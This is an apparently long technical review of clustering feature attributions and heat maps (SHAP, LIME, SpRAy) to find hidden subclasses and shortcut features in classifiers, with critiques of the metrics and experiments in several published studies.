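Besides DBSCAN and k-means, step 5 can use agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every example in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, so the user has to decide when to stop.

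For step 6, the usual score is

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing an example's cluster reduces uncertainty about its subclass. The expected MI is the average MI of random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. AMI drops quickly as mistakes accumulate. With two subclasses of equal size and two clusters of equal size, AMI is about 0.53 when 90% of the examples are in the right cluster, 0.19 when 75% are, and 0.03 when 60% are.

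### Supervised clustering in 2018

Lundberg and colleagues proposed clustering attributions partly because raw features can have different units, such as dollars, metres or years. Clustering raw features therefore requires choosing how many dollars count as much as one year. Attributions are all in the units of the model's output, so a clustering program can compare them directly.

They trained XGBoost with 500 trees on census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and used agglomerative clustering on the attributions of 2,000 people. To measure how well this worked, they replaced each person's prediction with the average for their group and calculated

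R² = 1 − (variance of the predictions within groups / total variance of the predictions)

R² is 1 when every person is a separate group, and it falls to 0 as the clustering merges everyone into one group. If the attributions represent the model well, R² should stay high for longer as groups merge. Lundberg and colleagues compared SHAP with the Saabas method, which follows an example down each tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average output. SHAP kept R² higher on the census data and, by a wider margin, on a dataset for predicting cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease from 200 measures of gene activity.

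This test had no hidden subclasses to recover, and R² would be a poor measure of whether a method recovered them. R² is higher when the predictions within each group are more similar, even if the model reached them in different ways. In Layout 2, a grouping into "merged" and "other" already has an R² of 1, so separating A from B cannot improve it.

### Four datasets turned into two-class problems

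Schulz and colleagues compared attribution clusters with withheld labels on four datasets:

- The synthetic data have 50 features and 16 classes, with one class at each corner of a four-dimensional cube.
- Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.
- The brain data come from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They consist of 164 measurements of grey and white matter for each of 10,000 people, whom the researchers divided into four equally large age groups.
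- The cancer data, from the Cancer Genome Atlas, give the activity of 60,498 genes in tissue from 8,500 patients, with six immune subtypes.

They merged the first three classes of each dataset, except for the brain scans, where they merged the youngest and oldest quarters. They labeled all remaining classes "other". They then trained a random forest on the two labels, computed SHAP attributions, and applied agglomerative clustering to both the raw features and the attributions. The table gives the AMI for each.

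| Dataset | Merged classes | Raw features | Attributions | Raw features after t-SNE | Attributions after t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 of 16 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Brain scans | youngest and oldest quarters | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cancer | 3 of 6 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Attributions did better than raw features on every dataset, even after reducing dimensions with PCA or Isomap. The average gain was 0.45. The cancer result is the most encouraging for medical use because the raw data have seven times as many features as patients.

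An AMI of about 0.6 is hard to interpret when there are three subclasses, because very different clusterings can produce it. If the subclasses are equally large and the mistakes are spread evenly, about 88% of the examples are in the right cluster. But a clustering that splits one subclass into two pure clusters and leaves the other two completely mixed in a third would have an AMI of 0.58 or 0.65, depending on how the program defines the maximum. The paper does not report which subclasses the clusters confused.

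For the synthetic data, t-SNE raised the AMI from 0.59 to 0.97, so the attributions already contained nearly all the information needed to separate the subclasses. The agglomerative clustering had missed some of it. A calculation for an idealized version of these data suggests why. Suppose that the four relevant features are yes/no, all 16 corners are equally common, and the model always gives the correct probability. If the merged class consists of the corners (1,1,1,1), (0,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0), the attribution vectors are:

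| Corner | Attributions for x1 to x4 |
|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | (0.03, 0.32, 0.23, 0.23) |
| (0,1,1,1) | (−0.03, 0.31, 0.27, 0.27) |
| (1,1,0,0) | (0.23, 0.28, 0.15, 0.15) |

The vectors for the first two corners are about 0.07 apart, while the third is at least 0.24 from both, so a program could easily join the first two.

If Schulz and colleagues had merged any two corners instead, the vectors would have been identical in this idealized case. By the sum rule, the vector at corner A is the sum of A's attributions from the A-score and the B-score. The attributions from the B-score depend only on which features differ between A and B, and those features are the same when we start from B. Layouts 1 and 3 are examples, since each merges two single cells. With three merged corners, each has a different pair of neighbours, so the vectors can differ. The number of merged classes can therefore determine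 whether this kind of test succeeds.

The score of 0.00 for raw Fashion-MNIST images is surprisingly low. In the dataset's standard order, the first three classes are T-shirts, trousers and pullovers, and trousers have a very different outline from the other two. Even crude pixel clustering should pick up some of that difference. The paper doesn't explain the score, so the improvement from 0.00 to 0.61 may partly reflect a weak baseline.

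### Why brain age did badly

Clustering the brain-scan attributions gives an AMI of only 0.15, which hardly supports Schulz and colleagues' conclusion that the subtypes are easy to see in both the brain and the cancer attributions. With two clusters of equal size, that AMI corresponds to about 72% of people in the right cluster, compared with about 62% for raw features and 50% for guessing.

The choice of which classes to merge may explain this result. With the youngest and oldest people in one class, the classifier has to separate both ends of the age range from the middle. Suppose it used a single brain measurement that declined steadily with age. It would output 1 for the youngest quarter, 0 for the two middle quarters, and 1 for the oldest quarter. The average output would be 0.5, so the measurement would get an attribution of +0.5 in young and old people alike. The attribution therefore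 couldn't distinguish the two subclasses, even though the raw measurement would separate them perfectly.

More measurements of the same kind would not help, because each would also raise the score at both ends. The attributions could differ only if the measurements useful for recognising young brains differed from those useful for recognising old ones, for example because some regions shrink mainly in old age. Such a difference may explain the 0.15. Merging two neighbouring age groups at one end of the range would have caused a different problem, because a single age cut-off would then separate the merged class from the rest, as x1 does in Layout 1.

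The classifier may also have been inaccurate, since brain structure indicates a person's age only roughly. On the synthetic data, t-SNE uncovered a difference that the first clustering had missed, but on the brain attributions it lowered the AMI slightly, to 0.12. This suggests that the attributions contained little information about the subclasses, which fits both explanations.

### What the comparison leaves open

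The forest's accuracy would help to decide between these explanations, but neither the published paper nor the preprint by Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), *Clusters in Explanation Space*, reports it. Neither states whether the clustered attributions came from the forests' training examples. Each dataset has only one merge and no repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much the AMI would vary with a different choice of classes.

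A more basic problem is that the comparison changes two things at once. The attributions come from a model trained on the labels, while clustering the raw features does not use them. Only four dimensions matter in the synthetic data, so discarding the features that the forest does not use might by itself improve the raw clustering considerably.

Forest proximity would have been a fairer baseline because it also depends on the labels, and the researchers could have calculated it from the forests they had already trained. If clustering by shared leaves also gave an AMI of 0.6, the improvement would come from using a trained forest, and Shapley values would add little. Attributions would not necessarily do better than proximity, since proximity separates the subclasses in Layout 3 and SHAP does not.

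### Irises and handwritten digits

Kage and Andreadis called their version of the procedure "class introspection". In a longer report on the same project, Kage (2021) describes first trying it on Iris, a small dataset of petal and sepal measurements from three species. With LIME, the attributions for some species scattered in an odd four-sided pattern, even though a random forest had classified the test flowers perfectly. With XGBoost and SHAP instead, most flowers of each species fell in one cluster.

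Kage then merged the species *setosa* and *versicolor*, and the method failed to recover them. XGBoost learned to recognise the remaining species, *virginica*, and treated everything else as the merged class. This merge closely resembles Layout 1. *Setosa* has the smallest petals and *virginica* the largest, so one cut-off on petal size separates most *virginica* flowers from both of the others. The attributions split the merged class into groups that did not match the species. Someone without the original labels could have mistaken these groups for real subclasses.

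Kage and Andreadis used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, because merging two digits still leaves eight other classes. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers, which was 97.91% accurate with all ten labels and 97.92% after they merged 1 with 8. They used SHAP with DeepLIFT because LIME's explanations covered patches of neighbouring pixels, which were too coarse for this purpose. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the difference back to the individual pixels.

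PCA reduced the 784 attributions for each image to five numbers. DBSCAN then found two clusters in the merged class of 1s and 8s, and one in the 4s, which served as a control. Kage later improved the procedure by computing a single PCA for all the digits, using only the attributions for the network's predicted label. With this version, the merged class of 0s and 1s again formed two large clusters, while every other digit formed one.

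For comparison, they applied PCA and DBSCAN to the raw pixels with a range of distance settings. This separated 0 from 1 but not 1 from 8, so the attributions had a clear advantage for one of the two pairs they describe in detail.

Kage and Andreadis repeated the attribution clustering for all 45 pairs of digits and built a web page for viewing the results. Kage counted a run as successful if the merged class split in two and the other classes didn't. Kage and Andreadis don't report how many runs succeeded or give an AMI or similar score. Their charts show how many images each cluster contains, but two large clusters don't necessarily correspond to the two original digits.

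They also mention practical problems that could affect any of the runs. SHAP occasionally gave a single pixel an attribution several orders of magnitude larger than any other, which distorted the PCA and could ruin the result. DBSCAN was also sensitive to its distance setting, which a researcher can adjust until the right clusters appear only if the subclasses are already known.

### Groups that rely on different features

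Two other studies used simulated data in which one feature determines the label for some examples and another feature determines it for the rest. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, generated values for features A and B as follows:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, class 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Group 1, class 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
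| Group 2, class 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Group 2, class 2 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

One test of GAM, a method for clustering attributions, used a network with four hidden units that was 99% accurate. LIME was used to explain its predictions on 2,000 test examples, which fell into two groups according to which feature determined the label. GAM ignores the signs of the attributions and compares how two examples rank the features. It then groups the examples with k-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses a real example as the centre of each cluster. When the two groups were equally common, GAM found clusters of 953 and 1,047 examples. When feature A determined the label for 75% of the examples, it found clusters of 1,436 and 564, while a perfect result would have been about 1,500 and 500.

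These cluster sizes are close to the correct ones, but the paper does not report how many examples were in the right cluster. The test was also easy, because both features are below 2 in group 1 and above 3 in group 2. Clustering the raw features would have separated the groups without any model.

Discarding the signs can also erase a split. In the Layout 2 example with log-odds, the attribution vectors for the three merged cells were (2, −2), (2, 2) and (−2, 2), which all become (2, 2) without their signs. Comparing ranks also loses information. With two features, two examples are at distance zero whenever they rank the features in the same order, even if the features contribute 51% and 49% in one example and 99% and 1% in the other.

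In *SUBPLEX*, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used a similar test while developing an interactive tool for exploring clusters of attributions. They generated 10,000 points, trained a random forest to 99.95% accuracy, and explained the points with LIME. Feature A had larger attributions in the half of the points where it determined the class, and feature B had larger attributions in the other half.

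They then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers from 0 to 0.5 to the attribution vectors, and ran k-means with and without PCA. On average, each random column adds about 0.042 to the squared distance between two points, so 1,000 columns add about 42. The two real attributions can add at most 2 if both lie between 0 and 1. Without PCA, agreement with the true groups fell sharply as the number of columns grew. With PCA, agreement was much more stable and the clustering ran faster.

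Chan and colleagues measured agreement by the Rand index, the share of pairs of examples that are together in both the clusters and the true groups, or apart in both. Unlike AMI, the index does not correct for chance, so a random division into two halves scores about 0.5. The experiment is good evidence for reducing the number of dimensions before clustering, but weaker evidence about attributions, because Chan and colleagues added the random columns after running LIME. A noisy input feature might have affected the model and its attributions differently. The groups were also separate in the raw data, as in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues.

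### One class with two routes

The simulations in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (October 2025) and *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (April 2026) avoid this weakness, because their raw data form no clusters. Both use ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5, and give each point a score for each of three classes:

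class 1 score = 4·x1·x2 + 4·x1 + 4·x2 + weak terms

class 2 score = 4·x1·x2 − 4·x1 − 4·x2 + weak terms

class 3 score = 0

The weak terms multiply each of the other eight features by a random coefficient. Each class's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, and the researchers drew each label at random from these probabilities. Class 1 therefore consists mostly of points where x1 and x2 are both positive, class 2 of points where both are negative, and class 3 of points where they have opposite signs, which can happen in two ways, with x1 positive and x2 negative or the reverse.

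The match is only approximate. At (3, −0.5), for example, the class 1 score is 4, so class 1 is the most likely label even though the signs differ. If we ignore the weak terms, this happens for about a quarter of the points with opposite signs, all of them near an axis. Class 3 should then contain about 37% of the points, and it contained 170 of the 450 points (38%) in the April 2026 test set.

We can use these formulas to check whether attributions should reveal the two routes. Both features are independent and average 0, so x1 receives its own term and half of the term it shares with x2. Its attribution is 4·x1 + 2·x1·x2 for the class 1 score and −4·x1 + 2·x1·x2 for the class 2 score. These are the attributions for x1 and x2 at two typical points of class 3:

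| Score | Point (3, −3) | Point (−3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−6, −30) | (−30, −6) |
| Class 2 | (−30, −6) | (−6, −30) |
| Class 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

At (3, −3), the negative x2 is the main reason the point is not in class 1, and the positive x1 is the main reason it is not in class 2. At (−3, 3), the features swap roles. Both studies clustered the attributions for all three scores together, so the two routes should appear as separate clusters.

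If the researchers had merged classes 1 and 2 into one "other" class, the attributions would not have shown the split. Reversing the signs of x1 and x2 swaps the class 1 and class 2 scores, which leaves the probability of class 3 unchanged. The background data are symmetric in the same way. Every point on one route would therefore have a mirror image on the other with the same attributions for x1 and x2, as in Layout 3. The weak terms would disturb this symmetry slightly, but they are unrelated to the two routes. Both simulations therefore test a case where the labels of the other classes are detailed enough to reveal the split.

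In October 2025, the researchers trained an XGBoost model that was 90% accurate on test data. They computed each point's attributions with models that had not trained on it, to avoid explaining memorised noise, and averaged the attributions over repeated runs. They displayed the attribution vectors with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that can handle clusters of different densities. The four clusters matched class 1, class 2 and the two routes to class 3.

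With a finer clustering, class 1 also split in two. The new clusters differed mainly in one of the weak features, which had large negative values in one cluster. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can pick up minor influences without losing the main pattern. But the simulated values of that feature are spread evenly from −5 to 5, so the clustering divided a continuous range rather than finding a separate group of points with low values.

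The April 2026 study used the same formulas to compare a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network. Their accuracies were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96, and the two subgroups of class 3 were visible with all three. The researchers clustered the attributions of one model and used those clusters to colour the plots of the other two. The colours agreed well by eye, but the paper gives no AMI for this agreement.

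The decision tree also produced many small clusters, which matched its leaves because examples in the same leaf tend to get very similar attributions. Someone who counted these clusters without knowing the true classes would have found far too many subclasses. XGBoost adds up many trees, which smooths out most of the small differences between leaves.

In one of the same study's experiments, the most accurate model had the least useful attributions. On MNIST, with all ten digits labelled, a decision tree was 80% accurate, XGBoost was 96% accurate, and a convolutional network, which detects the same strokes and edges anywhere in an image, was 98% accurate. XGBoost's attributions formed clusters that matched the digits, but the convolutional network's attributions formed matching clusters only for 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the other six digits were mixed together. The researchers' explanation is that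 the same stroke can fall on different pixels in different images, so two similar 3s can have attribution vectors that barely overlap. Kage and Andreadis used a network that was not convolutional, which may partly explain why their clusters were clearer.

### The experiments side by side

| Study | Model | Attribution method | Merged classes or hidden groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and colleagues | XGBoost | SHAP | none | higher R² than the Saabas method on two datasets |
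| Schulz and colleagues, synthetic | random forest | SHAP | 3 of 16 corners of a cube | AMI 0.59, raw features 0.08 |
| Schulz and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | random forest | SHAP | 3 of 10 kinds of clothing | AMI 0.61, raw features 0.00 |
| Schulz and colleagues, brain scans | random forest | SHAP | youngest and oldest quarters | AMI 0.15, raw features 0.04 |
| Schulz and colleagues, cancer | random forest | SHAP | 3 of 6 immune subtypes | AMI 0.68, raw features 0.10 |
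| Kage, irises | XGBoost | SHAP | *setosa* and *versicolor* | a split that did not match the species |
| Kage and Andreadis, digits | neural network | SHAP with DeepLIFT | all 45 pairs of digits | two clusters for 1 and 8 and for 0 and 1, no overall score |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | neural network | LIME | two groups relying on different features | clusters of 953 and 1,047 (balanced), 1,436 and 564 (75/25) |
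| Chan and colleagues | random forest | LIME | two groups relying on different features | recovery much more robust to noise with PCA |
| *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* | XGBoost | SHAP, all three class scores | one class with two routes | both routes found |
| *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* | decision tree, XGBoost, neural network | SHAP, all three class scores | one class with two routes | both routes found with every model, plus many small clusters for the tree |

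## Clustering heat maps within one image class

People usually display an image's attribution vector as a heat map, with one number per pixel. Unlike age in a table of patients, a pixel doesn't mean the same thing in every example. The top left pixel may belong to a horse's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next. Two heat maps can therefore differ simply because the object is in a different position, as with the strokes of handwritten digits.

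Suppose a network recognises horses by their heads, and each heat map gives an attribution of 1 to the single pixel containing the head and 0 to all others. If the head is on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, the distance between the two heat maps is √2. If the network relies on a caption in the corner of a third photograph instead, that heat map is also √2 from each of the others. Distance alone can't distinguish a new position from a new way of recognising a horse. But if many photographs have a caption in the same corner, their heat maps are identical and form a tight cluster. Clustering heat maps pixel by pixel is therefore better suited to finding captions and borders than kinds of object.

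This is less of a problem in some datasets, such as Fashion-MNIST, where the garments are all centred and about the same size. That uniformity probably helped attribution clustering to separate them.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

The best-known method for clustering heat maps is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced because inspecting thousands of heat maps one at a time takes too long. It has five steps:

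1. Compute a heat map for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Build a graph that records how similar the heat maps are to each other.
4. Use the eigenvalues of that graph to estimate how many clusters there are.
5. Form the clusters and show them to a person, who works out what each one means.

The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units that feed into it:

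Ri = Σj (zij / Σk zkj) × Rj

Here, Rj is the relevance of unit j, and zij is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 8, and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score, whereas SHAP values add up to the score minus a base value.

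Shrinking the heat maps makes the analysis faster and statistically easier. It should also reduce the effect of small movements, since a coarse heat map changes little when an object shifts by a few pixels.

For the third step, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a common way to build the graph. It connects each heat map only to its nearest neighbours, with a similarity of

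sij = exp(−dij² / 2σ²)

where dij is the distance between heat maps i and j, and the user chooses σ. The similarity is 1 for identical heat maps and close to 0 for distant ones. The program then computes the eigenvalues of the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S. S contains all the similarities, D has each heat map's total similarity to the others on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.

These eigenvalues measure how nearly the graph falls apart into separate pieces. A graph with k unconnected pieces has k eigenvalues equal to 0, and weak links between the pieces raise all but one of them slightly. Take four heat maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair:

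| Similarity between pairs | Eigenvalues of L | Largest gap | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | after the second | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0.18, 1.91, 1.91 | after the second | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 | after the first | 1 |

The position of the large gap, called the eigengap, gives the number of clusters. The eigenvectors show which heat maps belong together. In the second row, the eigenvector for 0.18 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the two pairs. SpRAy uses the first few eigenvectors to give each heat map a short list of coordinates, which an algorithm such as k-means can then cluster.

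### Horses and source tags

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects. They compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses very accurately. The neural network relied mostly on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on a source tag, which is text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

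They confirmed this by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse, but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The researchers call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

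Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horse images. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two, it relied on the source tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. The tag probably formed two clusters because resizing tall and wide images to the same shape puts it in different places.

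The clustering worked as intended, correctly showing that the classifier has several ways of arriving at "horse". But it split the photographs by their source, their orientation, and what else was in the picture, so the four groups are not hidden subclasses of horses. The same horse could appear in a photograph with a tag and in one without.

The researchers had also already noticed the tag in individual heat maps, so SpRAy did not discover it. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected. The neural network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of images that weren't square. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to use the padding this produced as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, but large eigengaps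 for the aeroplane class led them to it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which supports their interpretation.

### Larger collections and shared artefacts

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that SpRAy still required a lot of manual work. Most early uses involved only hundreds of images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million images, so checking every class by hand is impractical. Their extension of SpRAy, first released in 2019, scores how separable the clusters in each class are, so a person can start with the classes that split most clearly.

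A high score doesn't explain why the heat maps split. Anders and colleagues note that deciding whether a feature is an artefact or a legitimate clue often depends on expert knowledge and on what people expect from the model. Wooden hurdles, for example, are a reasonable clue that a photograph shows a riding competition but a poor basis for recognising horses in a field.

A score for separable clusters may also miss an artefact that every image shares. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, trained networks on 990 brain scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from people without it. Skull-stripping, a common preparation step that removes everything except the brain, raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. Accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6% after the researchers turned the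 stripped scans into pure black and white, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. The heat maps were concentrated at the edge of the brain.

Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks relied mainly on the outline introduced by skull-stripping. This is less clearly a mistake than relying on a source tag, because Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain. They also used spectral clustering of the heat maps, the technique behind SpRAy, to compare features and study misclassified scans. Their main evidence, however, comes from preparing the same scans in different ways. Since skull-stripping affects scans of patients and healthy people alike, reliance on the outline would not necessarily split either class.

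Tinauer and colleagues first warped each brain scan to fit a standard template, so a given position corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in everyone. This gives brain scans an advantage over ordinary photographs.

### A reproducibility study on five datasets

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy as a source of group labels, which mark the training images that contain a misleading feature. Many methods for correcting a biased classifier require these labels, but they are rarely available. The researchers first used a simple example of MNIST digits in which half of the 0s were red and all other digits, including the remaining 0s, were white. The heat maps for the 0s formed two clear clusters, one where the network relied on colour and another where it relied on shape.

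Their main experiments used five harder datasets. Each had two classes defined by a correct feature, plus a misleading feature that usually goes with one class. For every dataset except Follicles, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature appears in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, which leaves 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the misleading feature, and only the other class has a rare group of 10. Follicles kept its natural proportions.

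The networks learned to rely on the misleading features. On the symmetric version of Squares, for example, accuracy was 97.5% on validation images with the same imbalance, but 51.1% on a test set where all four combinations of features were equally common.

Each percentage in the next table is the share of images SpRAy placed in a rare group that actually belonged there.

| Dataset | Correct feature | Misleading feature | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
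|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| CelebA Smiling | whether the person is smiling | opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% | no usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | whether the person is blond | gender | no usable labels | no usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | signs of cancer in tissue | colour cast from the hospital | none for healthy tissue, 73% for cancer | 82% |
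| Follicles | layers of cells around an egg | size of the follicle | 76% and 63% (only one version) | – |

Only Squares gave consistently accurate labels. The lowest figure is the 20% for CelebA Smiling, where SpRAy's group had 30 images, including 6 of the 10 real exceptions. Exceptions were ten times as common in that group as in the whole class, which would help someone looking for a problem, but using the group as a set of labels would mislabel 24 images.

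Delzer and Bender suggest that tiny groups and complex features made the task difficult, but group size cannot be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images were divided evenly between two hospitals, yet only 71% of one SpRAy group and 65% of the other were correct. The figure for the rare group of cancer images was higher, at 82%.

SpRAy failed on the symmetric version of Camelyon17 for a different reason. Images from one hospital were pinkish and those from the other were more purple, and the researchers expected the clusters to follow this difference. But a few of the pinkish images also had a black bar across part of the picture. By chance, all of these images were in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped the healthy images by the bar instead of the colour. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender.

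These clusters count as failures because they don't match the groups the researchers had chosen, but they may still accurately reflect how the classifier works. The black bar appeared in only one class, so the network could have learned to use it, and the researchers suspect that background colour was also linked to hair colour in their sample. They had no labels for either feature and didn't test this further. A poor match with the expected groups therefore doesn't show that the clusters are meaningless, and even a tight cluster isn't necessarily a subclass.

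Mistakes in SpRAy's labels can also affect later steps. On Follicles, one correction method raised average accuracy across the four groups from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. Another method reached 78.3% with SpRAy's labels and 76.6% with the true ones, so some of these differences are probably noise.

### Grouping by eye

People made all the SpRAy labels in the table by drawing boundaries around clusters on a plot. Delzer and Bender also tried k-means, agglomerative clustering, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, but these almost never produced usable labels, though DBSCAN occasionally did. On one class of Squares, the groups drawn by hand matched the true ones almost perfectly, while three of the four algorithms did badly.

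The plots depended on many choices, most importantly which layer of the network the relevances came from. For Squares, a middle layer worked better than the second-to-last one, but for the other datasets, layers near the end usually worked best. UMAP often broke the larger group into several pieces, while t-SNE tended to show a gradual change from one group to the other. The heat maps for CelebA were easy to interpret but often clustered badly, while less readable ones for Squares clustered well.

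The researchers knew which groups they were looking for and could keep adjusting the settings until those groups appeared. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found them. Such a person might also find groups that aren't there. Suppose they try six layers, five numbers of eigenvectors and two kinds of plot, which gives 60 plots. If each plot independently has a 5% chance of showing a convincing but meaningless split, the chance of at least one such split is about 95%. The real figure would be lower because plots of the same images are not independent, but a single striking plot out of 60 is still weak evidence.

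Matching known groups by hand therefore shows that the heat maps contain the information, but not that the method would have discovered the groups. A fairer test would give the plots to people who don't know the misleading feature and count how often they find it. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2022 that post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a model is trained, may fail to reveal a misleading signal the user doesn't already suspect. The aeroplane padding shows that such discoveries are possible, but we can't estimate how often they happen from one success.

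Grouping heat maps by eye is less of a problem if a separate test follows. Cutting out the source tag and changing the padding both altered the classifiers' outputs. These results would be just as convincing if the researchers had guessed the cause without clustering. A test like this is harder when the subclasses are two kinds of object, because there may be no single part of the image to remove.

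### Comparing concepts instead of pixels

Comparing heat maps from deeper in the network is one way to deal with moving objects. A layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. In later layers, a channel may respond to something people can name, such as a mouth or a watermark. Concept relevance propagation is a version of LRP that passes relevance only through selected channels, which gives a separate heat map for each concept.

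Adding up the relevance in each channel removes information about where in the image it occurred. Suppose one channel responds to horses' heads and another to source tags. A photograph with a head on the left and one with a head on the right might both have the vector (0.9, 0.1), while a photograph recognised by its tag has (0.1, 0.9). The first two are at distance 0 from each other and about 1.13 from the third. The pixel heat maps at the start of this section could not separate photographs recognised by a head from those recognised by a tag.

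This works only if the channels match useful concepts. Delzer and Bender used concept relevance propagation for all their SpRAy experiments and tried several layers, but still got no usable labels for CelebA Blond. They suggest that gender is difficult because a network has to combine many simpler clues, such as hairstyle, beard and chin shape. The relevance could then be spread over many channels, differently for each face.

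ExMap also clusters heat maps and uses the groups to retrain a classifier. Its results were similarly uneven in the comparison with CAPRA, where it did far better on chest x-rays than on retinal photographs. Success on one image collection therefore seems to be a poor predictor of success on another.

### Ranking groups within a class

Researchers can also use heat maps to compare groups found in some other way. In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) use k-means to cluster each class's images by the network's activations near its last layer, much as GEORGE clusters representations. They then combine four images from two clusters into a square mosaic, run the network on it, and compute a heat map with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its effect on the class score and keeps only the evidence in favour of the class.

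The score for one cluster against another is

dominance = relevance in the first cluster's images / relevance in the whole mosaic

If the first cluster's two images have a total relevance of 55 and the second cluster's two have 25, the first cluster's dominance is 55/80, or about 0.69. The researchers average this score over 25 mosaics. A value near 0.5 means neither cluster dominates.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five clusters per class. Babies seen from the front dominated babies seen from the side, who dominated babies lying further away in bed. Colourful trains seen from the side dominated darker trains seen from the front. The least dominant clusters tended to have few similar images in the training data, so low dominance may be a sign that the network has seen too few examples of that kind.

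Dominance is a weak test of whether the clusters are real subclasses. K-means returns five clusters regardless of how many natural groups a class has. Santos and colleagues found two clusters of similar-looking trains, neither of which dominated the other. One aeroplane cluster in CIFAR-10 had only three images. With so many comparisons, a significant difference may also be due to chance. Five clusters form ten pairs, so the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 require 1,000 tests, and about 50 would pass a 5% threshold by chance if no cluster dominated any other.

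## When clusters of attributions mislead

Attributions can form clusters within a merged class that has no hidden subclasses. The clusters may come from the clustering algorithm, the structure of the model, the way credit is divided between similar features, or the encoding of the data. This is the opposite of the error in Layout 3, where the attributions missed a real split.

### Clusters cut from a continuous range

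Many clustering algorithms divide the data even if it has no separate groups. Suppose that only one feature matters, and that its attributions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the merged class. K-means with two clusters splits them at 0.5, which accounts for 75% of the variance. With k clusters the share is 1 − 1/k², or 94% for four clusters. Clusters can therefore account for most of the variance even when the class has no subclasses.

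A common measure of how distinct clusters are is the silhouette score. For each example it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other examples in the same cluster, and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. The evenly spread attributions, cut at 0.5, score 0.63. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would therefore accept two clusters where there are none.

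Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, observed this problem in real data, using models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models (linear classifiers that output a probability), one for each combination of 100 training-test splits and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. Bensmail then averaged each model's attributions over 200 test patients and clustered the models by these averages. The clusters contain models rather than patients, so the study does not test for hidden subclasses, but the clustering problem is the same.

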